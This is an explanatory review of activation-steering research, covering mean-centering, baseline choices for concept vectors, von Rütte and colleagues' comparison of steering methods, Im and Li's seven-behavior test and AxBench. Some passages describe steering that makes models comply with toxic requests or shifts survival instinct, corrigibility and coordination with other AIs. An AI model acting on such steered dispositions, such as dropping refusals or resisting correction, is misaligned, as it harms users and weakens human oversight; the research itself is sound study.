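The toxicity experiment did include a version without centering. GPT-2 Small received the first halves of toxic internet comments and wrote the rest, and two classifiers scored the results for toxicity and positive sentiment. One steering vector came from short paragraphs of loving text by GPT-3.5, and another came from non-toxic comments. The researchers also tested Turner and colleagues' vector for "Love" minus "Hate". They chose the steering strengths that gave the least toxicity. The centered loving vector did best on both measures, ahead of its uncentered version and "Love" minus "Hate". The centered non-toxic vector reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive, so the choice of dataset gave some control over side effects.

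These scores don't measure fluency, so choosing the steering strength only to minimize toxicity can favor a vector that makes the model repeat itself. In one sample continuation, the model steered with the loving vector wrote mostly variations on "I love you" and "forever". The comparison with Turner and colleagues' method changes both the baseline and the data, since mean-centering used hundreds of generated paragraphs and their method used a single pair of words. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, goes beyond the evidence when it reports that mean-centering lowers toxicity more than existing steering methods do, because the experiment included only one existing method, with one pair of prompts. Jorgensen and colleagues themselves describe mean-centering as comparable to that method.

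Jorgensen and colleagues got their strongest numerical result with function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2023. A function vector makes the model perform a task instead of changing its topic or tone. For example, adding the vector for "country to capital" while the model reads "England:" should make it answer "London". A simple way to compute a function vector is to average the activations over prompts that contain several solved examples of the task. Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the average activation over general text from this vector, then tested the vector with and without the subtraction in GPT-J-6B on prompts that contained no examples.

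Mean-centering raised average accuracy over six tasks at layer 15 from 29.2 percent to 45.7 percent. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French, while antonyms, capitalization, past tenses and plurals improved only slightly. The 2023 experiments do not compare centering with Todd and colleagues' more complicated method, for which the plain average was only a baseline. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) builds function vectors by averaging each selected attention head's output over 50 prompts and summing the averages.

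Centering did not improve accuracy at every layer of GPT-J-6B. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where anisotropy was strongest, but differences in anisotropy between layers didn't seem to predict how well centering worked. This casts doubt on anisotropy as the explanation, but not on the result at layer 15. The offset may matter less where its direction has little effect on later layers, but the experiments did not test that.

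The researchers mainly compared mean-centering with no centering throughout. They ran no contrastive method for genres and function vectors because they saw no suitable opposite to subtract. The experiments are therefore good evidence for subtracting some baseline, but they do not show that general text is a better baseline than matched examples without the concept.

### Lists of words as a baseline

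Several later studies replace general text with a baseline that closely resembles the target. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice when someone adds a concept vector to their activations. To compute each word's vector, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the activation on the token just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with 100 other words.

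Because the prompts differ in only one word, one recording per concept can be enough, whereas mean-centering on varied text needs many examples for the noise to average out. But the subtraction doesn't cancel features of the word itself, such as how common it is.

A vector of this kind has a clear meaning in only one direction. Subtracting a "love minus hate" vector moves the model toward hate, but subtracting the "dust" vector moves it away from dust without moving it toward any particular concept. When Lindsey added the negatives of concept vectors at a suitable strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about as often as it did with the original vectors, but the words it reported, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible pattern.

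Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used the same 100 words with Gemma 3 4B, a 2025 model that processes text and images. They read the activation at the word because in early layers its meaning has not yet reached the end of the prompt. They report that without centering, the component shared by all words dominates the cosine similarities, so the offset is still a practical problem in newer models.

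They then checked what the vectors contained by turning them into pictures. For each concept, they adjusted an image until its activations pointed in the same direction as the vector for the word. They used a plain gray image as a separate baseline for the image activations. They then told GPT-5 the category and asked it to name what each picture showed. It recognized more than half of the animals and 70 percent of the seasons in pictures made from layer 1 vectors. Vectors containing only the shared offset could not have produced a different picture for each animal.

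The details of the method vary between papers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the prompt "Here is a word:" and 99 baseline words, and rescales every vector to length 1. It expresses steering strength relative to the length of a typical activation, so α = 1 adds a vector of that length. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses 50 baseline words for concrete nouns such as "trumpets", but for abstract concepts it compares 20 sentences that show the concept with 20 that show a contrasting one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* takes its concepts from Lindsey's work but computes each vector from 64 pairs of contrasting passages. The vector for xylophones still didn't make the model talk about xylophones, so the researchers excluded it.

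Subtracting one average removes only what is the same in every activation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied Lindsey's method to 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B and found that a single direction still accounted for 18.4 percent of the variance among the vectors. One end of it matched words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other "confused" and "ambiguous". The researchers then took vectors that the model usually detected and replaced only the part along a nearly identical direction with the same part of a vector it usually missed. The rate at which the model reported an injected thought fell from 66.1 to 39.0 percent. A centered vector can therefore affect behavior through a component that has little to do with the concept it is named after.

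### How the choice of baseline changes the vector

The baseline also helps determine what the vector means. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes Xu and colleagues' toolkit, says negative examples may be either opposite to the concept or independent of it. The two choices can give different directions. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for honest behavior and −1 for deceptive behavior, and the second is 1 whenever honesty is at issue in the text. Honest stories average (1, 1), deceptive stories (−1, 1) and general text (0, 0). Subtracting the deceptive average from the honest one gives (2, 0), which affects only honesty. Subtracting the general average instead gives (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the first vector and also makes the model talk about honesty.

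The second component is a drawback for character traits, because an honest model shouldn't keep bringing up honesty. It isn't one for genres, since a researcher who wants fantasy usually wants the model to write about fantasy subjects. Mean-centering therefore seems better suited to topics and genres, and contrastive examples to traits that have an opposite.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) define each concept together with its opposite, such as honesty with deception. They point out that the same concept gives different vectors when paired with different opposites. For each of 1,036 pairs, a language model wrote 1,000 stories for each side. It first wrote a shared setup, then used it to write one story for each side, to keep everything except the concept the same.

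Even with this matching, the averages needed a fair amount of data to give a stable direction. Vectors computed from eight stories per side already distinguished new stories well, with a random positive example scoring above a random negative one 81 to 93 percent of the time in the typical pair. But two vectors computed from separate sets of eight stories per side had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose to 0.91 to 0.93. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that a vector's direction is stable.

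When the baseline is the average of a set of related concepts, the centered vectors depend on which concepts are in the set. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) averages the activations for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and subtracts that average from the activations for each emotion. Suppose one number in each vector tracks pleasantness, and that happiness scores 1, surprise 0 and the other four −1. The average is −0.5, so the centered vector for surprise has a pleasantness of 0.5. Steering with it would make the text more pleasant just because the set contains more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones.

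Some studies of emotions use neutral text to clean up the vectors further. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies PCA to the average activations of 40 neutral stories, keeps enough directions to explain half of the variance, and removes the part of each emotion vector that lies along them. Unlike subtracting the neutral average, this can leave in the offset that neutral stories share, because PCA usually centers the data first and so finds only how the stories differ from one another. For example, if the raw vector is (10, 1, 2) and neutral stories vary only in the third number, the procedure returns (10, 1, 0), which still contains the offset.

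*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) avoids this by centering first. For each of eight emotions, it subtracts the average of the other seven, then removes the neutral directions. According to the paper, removing those directions may also discard information about sentiment, since neutral texts can vary along directions that matter for emotions.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared two baselines for computing concept vectors. They used three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the concepts in AxBench, a steering benchmark. The first baseline, used in ordinary difference in means, was the average activation over a shared set of AxBench texts that contain none of the concepts. The second was the grand mean, which is the average of the averages for all the concepts.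 Subtracting the grand mean gave vectors that steered better in all three models.

One possible reason is that texts written to express a concept share some features, whatever the concept is. The neutral texts lack these features, so subtracting their mean leaves the features in the vector, while subtracting the grand mean removes them. The test does not rule out other explanations, and it provides little evidence about general web text, which was not one of the baselines.

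Xenos and colleagues also tested how unbalanced examples of a concept affect its vector. They sorted the instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topic groups and computed vectors from two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90 percent of the examples came from a single group. The imbalance cut the average steering score of the vectors centered on the grand mean from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their cosine similarity with the dominant topic's direction reached 0.849, so about 72 percent of their squared length lay along that direction.

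When the researchers used each example's topic label to remove the topic direction, the score recovered to 0.583. In practice, the unwanted feature may be unlabeled. Their own method doesn't need topic labels. It keeps only the parts of the vector along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts do. Texts about the other concepts also vary by topic, so most of the topic component drops out. This method scored 0.543 on the unbalanced data.

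Mean-centering needs examples of other concepts for comparison, but not many. In a separate test on 20 AxBench concepts, adding 5 to 10 other concepts to the neutral set gave most of the benefit. The score was 0.811 with 10 and 0.814 with 20, and declined with 50. Those runs used the full method, so centering alone may need a different number.

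## How did three methods fare on truthfulness, humor, creativity, quality and appropriateness?

The claim that some concepts can't be steered comes largely from one comparison, which von Rütte and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Most earlier work on concept vectors had tested truthfulness, partly because a suitable dataset existed. The researchers wanted to know whether the same methods also worked for humor, creativity, quality and appropriateness. They compared difference in means, logistic regression and PCA, but not mean-centering.

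The comparison used four models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters and far less capable than current models. These were Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, each in a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version, which answers requests.

### The examples behind each concept

For truthfulness, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. They took one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. For humor, creativity and quality, they used the highest-rated and lowest-rated replies from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which people had rated the replies.

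The high-rated and low-rated OpenAssistant replies mostly answer different requests, so they aren't contrastive pairs. The code published with *concept guidance* (von Rütte, 2024) lists 16 of the most extreme examples for each concept. The humorous ones include a joke about two zebras and an answer to the riddle "When is a door not a door?", while the humorless ones include instructions for configuring software and a paragraph on labor economics. A humor vector computed from this data may partly represent being asked for a joke. The low-quality examples include "idk :p" and replies in Spanish and Chinese to English questions, so the quality vector may separate real answers from non-answers more than good answers from mediocre ones.

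Von Rütte and colleagues had to build a new dataset for appropriateness. They took real user requests, some toxic and some harmless, and had the chat version of Mistral write both a compliant reply and a refusal to each. They labeled a reply appropriate if it complied with a harmless request or refused a toxic one. For example, a refusal to explain where AI stands on a growth curve counted as inappropriate, and so did a story about the perfect murder.

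Each concept had 512 labeled examples. The researchers recorded activations for the first 16 tokens of each reply and treated every token as a separate example, so the 384 training replies gave up to 6,144 activations per layer. Compliance usually shows at the start of a reply, in words such as "Sorry" or "Sure", but humor may be harder to detect there because a joke often comes later.

They read and steered activations at the input to a layer's attention part, after the layer's rescaling step, rather than in the residual stream. They steered in the 8, 16, 24 or 32 layers where the method detected the concept best. After adding the vector, they restored each activation to its original length. For each combination of model, method and number of layers, the model answered 64 prompts at each of 31 steering strengths, some positive and some negative.

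Other language models then judged whether each answer showed the concept. The base version of Mistral 7B judged humor, creativity and quality using 16 labeled examples in its prompt, and it judged compliance using seven. For truthfulness, the researchers trained two copies of Mistral 7B, one to judge whether an answer was true and the other to judge whether it was informative.

### A score that counts fluency

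Steering a model very strongly can make it write gibberish, which a judge may still classify as humorous or creative. Researchers who counted only the judge's verdicts could prefer a steering strength that ruins the text. Von Rütte and colleagues therefore divided the effect of steering by the damage it did to the model's ability to predict text.

They measured this damage with perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about each next token in a text. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came i-th,

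perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N)

For example, if a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The researchers measured the steered model's perplexity on 128 high-quality OpenAssistant samples rather than on its own output. This avoids rewarding a model that repeats one sentence, since repetition is very easy to predict. But it can also penalize successful steering, because a model steered toward humor should assign lower probability to serious text, even if its jokes are fluent.

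The resulting score is called perplexity-normalized effect size. At each steering strength, the researchers took the change in the share of answers that show the concept and divided it by the ratio of the steered perplexity to the unsteered one. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest of these values. Here is an invented example:

| Steering strength | Answers showing the concept | Change | Perplexity | Perplexity ratio | Change divided by ratio |
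|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 5% | −0.25 | 20 | 4 | −0.0625 |
| −4 | 15% | −0.15 | 6 | 1.2 | −0.125 |
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.30 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 80% | 0.50 | 20 | 4 | 0.125 |

The score is 0.25 − (−0.125) = 0.375. A strength of 12 has the largest raw effect, but it also quadruples the perplexity, so a strength of 4 counts for more. Doubling the length of the vector would halve the strengths needed for the same effects but leave the score unchanged, provided the researcher tries a wide enough range of strengths. The score can therefore be used to compare methods that return vectors of different lengths.

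In practice, single measurements at high strengths are noisy, so the researchers fitted a curve and took the distance between its highest and lowest points:

normalized effect(α) ≈ (tanh(bα) + d) / exp(cα² − log PPL(0))

Here α is the steering strength and PPL(0) is the unsteered perplexity. The function tanh is almost linear near zero and then levels off, as the effect must also do once every answer shows the concept. The constant b sets how fast the effect grows, c sets how fast the perplexity grows, and d shifts the effect up or down.

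The curve explained from about 1 to almost 99 percent of the variation in the measurements, depending on the setting. The score is also hard to read as a percentage, because the highest in the study was 1.000 even though the measured rates behind it ranged only from 0.00 to 0.98. It is safest to use the scores for ranking and to check them against the raw rates.

### Detection

Logistic regression detected the concepts best and PCA worst. For appropriateness, logistic regression reached about 90 percent accuracy in the late layers of the Llama 2 chat model and about 85 percent in the Mistral chat model. It also overfitted the most, with the largest drop in accuracy from training to test examples.

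Von Rütte and colleagues also tried reading only the first 1, 2, 4 or 8 tokens of the reply. Difference in means detected the concepts about equally well each time, but PCA got worse as they added tokens. They suspect that more tokens bring in more unrelated variation, which makes the concept less likely to lie along the direction of greatest variance. People who use PCA normally choose prompts and tokens carefully to bring out the concept, but von Rütte and colleagues skipped this step to treat all three methods alike. Their results may therefore understate how well PCA works with carefully chosen data.

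Truthfulness, appropriateness and quality were easier to detect in the chat models than in the base models, while humor and creativity were about as easy to detect in both. The researchers expected this, because developers train chat models to be truthful, harmless and helpful but not to be funny.

Without steering, the Mistral chat model complied with 89.1 percent of the test requests, compared with 48.4 percent for Llama 2. Yet appropriateness was almost as easy to detect in Mistral as in Llama 2. A model can evidently represent the difference between appropriate and inappropriate replies without acting on it much.

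### Steering results by method and concept

Difference in means steered best on average. The table below shows the scores that von Rütte and colleagues report, averaged over the four models, using the best number of layers in each case. Compliance appears as a sixth concept because they scored the appropriateness vectors both by whether the answers were appropriate and by whether the model complied.

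| Concept | Difference in means | Logistic regression | PCA | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.513 | 0.227 | 0.542 | 0.427 |
| Quality | 0.367 | 0.217 | 0.234 | 0.273 |
| Truthfulness | 0.335 | 0.334 | 0.066 | 0.245 |
| Humor | 0.273 | 0.196 | 0.093 | 0.187 |
| Appropriateness | 0.120 | 0.135 | 0.215 | 0.156 |
| Creativity | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.028 | 0.094 |
| Average | 0.290 | 0.206 | 0.196 | 0.230 |

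PCA's overall average is close to logistic regression's only because of the scores on compliance and appropriateness, which use the same vectors. Over the other four concepts, difference in means averaged 0.276, logistic regression 0.218 and PCA 0.105. Difference in means scored highest in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and concept, logistic regression in seven and PCA in five. PCA's five were all for compliance or appropriateness.

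The advantage of difference in means also varies by concept. Difference in means tied with logistic regression on truthfulness, and the two were nearly equal on creativity. In the Llama 2 chat model, logistic regression did better overall, mainly because it scored 0.518 on compliance, while difference in means scored 0.136. Each method steered in the layers where it detected concepts best, so the methods often acted in different layers. Some of the differences in their results may therefore come from the layers instead of the directions.

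Scores depended heavily on the number of layers. For compliance in the Llama 2 chat model, the logistic-regression vectors scored 0.073 with 8 layers, 0.089 with 16, 0.518 with 24 and 0.187 with all 32. A researcher who tried only 16 layers could have concluded that this method barely affects compliance. The best number was 16 or 24 layers in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and concept, and it was never 32.

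The next table shows how often the judge found each concept in each model's answers, with separate rates for the two steering directions. It uses the setting with the best score and the largest steering strengths that kept perplexity below 10.

| Concept | Llama 2 chat | Llama 2 base | Mistral chat | Mistral base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.11 to 0.81 | 0.02 to 0.89 | 0.22 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.98 |
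| Quality | 0.28 to 0.95 | 0.00 to 0.64 | 0.22 to 0.98 | 0.00 to 0.72 |
| Truthfulness | 0.36 to 0.71 | 0.20 to 0.66 | 0.18 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| Humor | 0.26 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.71 | 0.21 to 0.83 | 0.28 to 0.75 |
| Creativity | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.23 to 0.59 | 0.30 to 0.43 |
| Appropriateness | 0.53 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.77 | 0.25 to 0.66 | 0.30 to 0.73 |

Steering changed how humorous the responses were in all four models. When asked how it was doing, the unsteered Llama 2 chat model replied that it was just an AI without feelings. When steered toward humor, it described "just another day in the life of a chatbot" and added a wink, and when steered away from humor, it explained that it had no physical body. The effect was weaker on technical requests. For example, when asked for a Java program, the steered model simply began writing one.

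Steering toward humor could also change the content of an answer. When asked who invented the first heat engine, the steered model told a story about a 19th-century inventor from Ohio named Cyrus Jones. The unsteered model's answer, that Robert Hooke invented it in 1698, was no more reliable.

Creativity had the lowest average score, but it also had the least accurate judge. On OpenAssistant replies with extreme ratings, the judges were right 92.4 percent of the time for humor, 88.9 percent for quality and 81.8 percent for creativity. The compliance judge was right 99.0 percent of the time on the model-written replies in the appropriateness dataset. If a judge is wrong equally often in both directions, its errors shrink the measured change in the rate. At 81.8 percent accuracy, the measured change is 2 × 0.818 − 1, or about 64 percent, of the true one. Correcting the average scores for this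 raises creativity from 0.094 to about 0.15 and humor from 0.187 to about 0.22, so creativity is still lower. Judge errors can therefore explain some of creativity's low score, but probably not all of it.

The judges' instructions define a creative answer as "funny, unexpected, inventive", so the creativity score partly measures humor. A reply that summarized *Treasure Island* as a sword fight between Kermit and Tim Curry served as a positive example of both creativity and humor. Von Rütte also had these judges read only the first 200 characters of each answer, so they would have missed any joke or original idea that came later.

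### How appropriateness turned into compliance

The appropriateness vectors mostly changed whether the model complied. Steering in one direction made the model accept both harmless and toxic requests more often, and steering in the other made it refuse both more often. Von Rütte and colleagues call this "concept confusion". Similarly, Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that steering a model toward happiness also made it more willing to comply.

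The definition of appropriateness shows how this could happen. Suppose that the first number in an activation is 1 when the reply complies and −1 when it refuses, and that the second is 1 when the request is toxic and −1 when it is harmless. There are four cases:

| | Harmless request | Toxic request |
|---|---|---|
| Reply complies | (1, −1), appropriate | (1, 1), inappropriate |
| Reply refuses | (−1, −1), inappropriate | (−1, 1), appropriate |

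If half of the requests are toxic, both the appropriate and the inappropriate replies average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero. No direction in this two-number space separates the two classes, because appropriateness depends on the combination of the two numbers.

If 70 percent of the requests are toxic, the appropriate replies average 0.3 × (1, −1) + 0.7 × (−1, 1) = (−0.4, 0.4), and the inappropriate ones average 0.3 × (−1, −1) + 0.7 × (1, 1) = (0.4, 0.4). The difference in means is (−0.8, 0), which points purely toward refusal because most of the appropriate replies are now refusals. This happens even though the labels are still balanced, with one appropriate and one inappropriate reply for every request.

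PCA can find the same direction even with balanced requests because it doesn't use the labels. The difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" is probably one of the largest sources of variation in the first 16 tokens of these replies. That would explain why PCA, the worst detector, had the highest average compliance score.

Logistic regression detected appropriateness with up to 90 percent accuracy, so real activations, unlike the two-number example, must contain something that reflects the combination of request and reply. They may, for instance, encode that a refusal is unexpected after a harmless request. The logistic-regression vectors affected compliance less than the others did, with an average score of 0.227, but their score for appropriateness was only 0.135. Detecting the combination in the activations was apparently not enough to steer the model with it.

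The positive appropriateness scores don't necessarily mean that any of the vectors worked as intended. Von Rütte's published code computes the compliance and appropriateness scores from the same answers. An answer counts as appropriate if the model complied with a non-toxic request or refused a toxic one. If the test requests aren't evenly split between toxic and non-toxic, a vector that controls only compliance will also change the appropriateness score.

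The highest appropriateness score, 0.414 for the Mistral base model, seems to come from a vector that controlled only compliance. PCA with 16 layers and strengths of −128 and 128 worked best for both compliance and appropriateness. At one strength, the model refused every request, so only the toxic requests received appropriate answers, and the appropriateness rate equaled the share of toxic requests. At the other, it complied with 98 percent of requests, so the appropriateness rate was close to the share of harmless requests. The two rates were 0.30 and 0.73, which add up to about 1, as expected if the vector controlled only compliance.

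This suggests that roughly 70 percent of the test requests were of one kind. The paper describes the requests as balanced, but the code removes attempts to trick the model (jailbreaks) and requests that only a program had labeled, which could have made the set unbalanced. A similar imbalance in the training data would also explain why difference in means found a compliance direction.

The Mistral chat model's figures fit the same explanation. Its best settings for the two concepts were again identical, and its rates are what one would expect from 48 toxic and 16 harmless requests. With that split, the model steered toward refusal would have complied with 25 percent of the harmless requests (4 of 16) and 21 percent of the toxic ones (10 of 48), so it would hardly have distinguished between them.

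The Llama 2 chat model reached an appropriateness rate of 0.94. A model that accepts or refuses everything could reach that rate only if nearly all the requests were harmless or nearly all were harmful. But the Llama model's developers had already trained it to refuse harmful requests, and the tables don't give its rate without steering, so the 0.94 may reflect that training more than any improvement from steering.

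### The best detector need not steer best

Li and colleagues suggested in 2023 that detection accuracy might indicate how well a vector steers. If so, researchers could choose vectors and layers without generating text. Von Rütte and colleagues compared accuracy with steering scores across all their vectors and found a clear correlation for truthfulness, but a very weak one or none for the other concepts.

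The averages by method show the same pattern. For truthfulness, PCA was poor at both detection and steering, while difference in means and logistic regression steered equally well. For quality and humor, logistic regression detected best but difference in means steered better, which testing truthfulness alone would not have shown. A classifier can gain accuracy from features that don't influence the model's output.

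Even so, the researchers used detection accuracy to choose the layers for steering. Their finding gives reason to suspect that a layer with low accuracy might have steered better than the ones they chose. They list several other choices they didn't explore, including the size and makeup of the training data and the use of different strengths or methods in different layers.

### Was every concept steered?

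The paper's introduction calls appropriateness "impossible to elicit", while its discussion says that the researchers managed to guide every concept, though each one "required separate attention". The conclusion says only that appropriateness remains difficult to elicit or is confused with another concept. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, repeats the stronger claim, summarizing the study as "finding that some concepts are not steerable".

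The tables support the discussion on truthfulness, humor and quality. All three responded to steering in every model, often by 40 percentage points or more. Humor needed tuning, though. With vectors from logistic regression, its score in the Llama 2 chat model rose from 0.078 with 8 layers to 0.346 with 24.

The evidence supports some control over creativity in the two chat models and very little in the Mistral base model. With 64 prompts, a rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. In the Mistral base model, steering raised creativity from 0.30 to 0.43. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, that difference is about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The differences in the chat models were about 3.5 and 4.4 standard errors.

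These estimates are probably somewhat too favorable. For each model and concept, the researchers chose the best of 12 combinations of method and number of layers, then reported its result on the same 64 prompts they had used to choose it, so some of the chosen combinations will have benefited from luck. Testing them on a second set of prompts would have shown how much of the effect remained and helped settle close comparisons, such as 0.346 for logistic regression against 0.333 for difference in means on humor in the Llama 2 chat model.

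The baseline may also have been faulty. In many of the printed samples, the unsteered Llama 2 chat model inserts the German word "Unterscheidung" into an otherwise English answer, whether the question is about a dog or a computer program. Since this happens without steering, the cause was more likely the prompt format or another part of the setup. This error makes that model's scores a little less certain.

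The tables don't support the claim that every concept was guided, because appropriateness may not have been. Its scores are above zero, but in both Mistral models, control over compliance alone can account for nearly all of the effect. Von Rütte released ready-made vectors for truthfulness, humor, creativity, quality and compliance, but none for appropriateness. Still, the results don't show that guiding appropriateness is impossible, because the study tested only three ways of computing a vector from one dataset, and the dataset's design may have caused the confusion with compliance.

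## Which read-out method steers best in later comparisons?

In the 2024 study of truthfulness, humor and other concepts, difference in means steered best on average, but the methods were often applied at different layers. Researchers have since compared them at the same layer and on many more concepts, and difference in means usually still steers better than PCA or a classifier. They have also tested sparse autoencoders and prompting, which the 2024 study left out. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept has steered better than nearly every vector.

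### Seven behaviors at one layer

Im and Li followed up their theorem, which favors difference in means, with an experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors. One of these was one-boxing, a preference for one of the two options in Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle.

Im and Li gave every method the same contrastive pairs, and they read and steered the residual stream at layer 13. For each method, they used validation questions to choose a steering strength from six values between 0.5 and 3. The table gives the percentage of new questions on which the steered model chose the answer that shows the behavior.

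| Behavior | Difference in means | Classifier | PCA of differences | PCA of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 52 | 48 | 48 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 82 | 68 | 62 |
| One-boxing | 64 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Refusal | 90 | 80 | 64 | 66 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 36 | 32 | 32 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 44 | 58 | 58 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 54 | 56 | 56 |
| Average | 75 | 57 | 53 | 53 |

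Difference in means came first on every behavior. It also worked best with negative strengths, which should make the behavior rarer. The average fell to 18 percent for difference in means, 28 percent for the classifier, and 41 and 45 percent for the two versions of PCA.

All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests 50 test questions per behavior. If so, each average has a standard error of less than 3 points. Difference in means leads by too much for chance to explain, but chance could explain why the classifier did slightly better than PCA.

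The lead may be partly due to vector length. Im and Li scaled the PCA vectors to a length of 1 and the classifier's vector to one standard deviation, but left the difference in means at its natural length. The PCA vectors often had almost no effect. Steering toward refusal with PCA of differences gave the refusing answer an average probability of 64.5 percent, and steering away from refusal gave it 63.0 percent. A vector that is much too short would have this little effect in any direction.

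Im and Li also plotted the activations for corrigibility. PCA's direction was wrong there as well, since it didn't separate the two classes. The classifier's vector separated them and pointed in a similar direction to the difference in means, but it was much shorter, so strengths above 3 might have closed part of the gap. The choice of layer may also have helped difference in means, because Im and Li picked layer 13 after testing several layers with that method.

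The classifier did better when the model wrote its own answers. For this test, Im and Li computed new vectors from the activations at the end of written-out answers and applied them at strengths of 1 and −1, without tuning. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each response showed the behavior. They measured a vector's effect as the average rating at 1 minus the average at −1.

The classifier had the largest effect on three of the seven behaviors: corrigibility (7.58 points, against 2.28 for difference in means), wealth seeking (2.52 against 0.44) and survival instinct (1.46 against 0.89). Difference in means had the largest effect on the other four, though its effect on coordination and refusal was less than half a point. Averaged over all seven behaviors, the classifier had a larger effect than difference in means (1.65 points against 1.09), but with corrigibility excluded, difference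 in means had the larger average effect (0.90 against 0.66).

Im and Li then considered only multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already favored the intended answer. Difference in means lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviors, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The classifier raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. Im and Li attribute this to the objective in their theorem, which covers only activations that start out negative. The vector's length could also matter, since a longer vector overshoots further.

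These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. For corrigibility, difference in means cut the probability of the corrigible answer by 44 points on the questions the model already got right, so the average on those questions was at most 56 percent afterward. Yet the average over all corrigibility questions was 86 percent. Both can be true only if the unsteered model favored the corrigible answer on less than a third of the questions. But with PCA of activations, the model chose that answer 62 percent of the time. That is probably close to its unsteered rate, since PCA barely moved the model in either direction. The two experiments may have used different steering strengths, or one of them may contain an error.

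### AxBench

Seven behaviors are a small sample, and Im and Li didn't check whether steering damaged the text. *AXBENCH*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), addresses both problems. It tests 500 concepts at each of two layers in two chat models that Google released in 2024, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Most of the concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, are much narrower than corrigibility.

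The list of concepts came from sparse autoencoders, which are also a source of concept vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to approximate activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder gives every direction a score, and most of the scores are zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its score and adds up the results. This training needs no labeled examples. Afterward, a language model writes a short label for each direction based on the texts where that direction scores highly. To steer toward a concept, a researcher can search the labels and use the matching direction as the concept vector.

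The other methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by answering instructions with responses that included the concept. The Gemma model wrote the negative examples by answering other instructions normally. The detection test set also contained harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept (C), whether it was relevant to the instruction (R) and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

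score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A response with a clear reference to the concept, full relevance and some awkward phrasing gets 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1), or 1.5. If the instruction asks for a pancake recipe and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent essay about the bridge gets 0, as does a perfect recipe that never mentions the bridge, which is what an unsteered model would normally write.

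The researchers chose the best strength for each method and concept using half of the instructions, then scored it on the other half. They scaled the difference in means, the PCA vectors and the probe's weights to length 1, and based each vector's range of strengths on how far activations extend along it. This makes a vector less likely to score poorly only because it is too short.

The table shows averages over both models and all four layers. A detection score of 1 means every positive example ranked above every negative one, and guessing would score 0.5.

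| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
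| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three versions) | Not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |

Three methods detected concepts best, with no statistically significant difference between them: difference in means, the probe, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced. But a classifier that used word counts instead of activations scored 0.914. Most of these concepts are evidently obvious from the wording, so we can learn little from the benchmark about detecting subtler ones.

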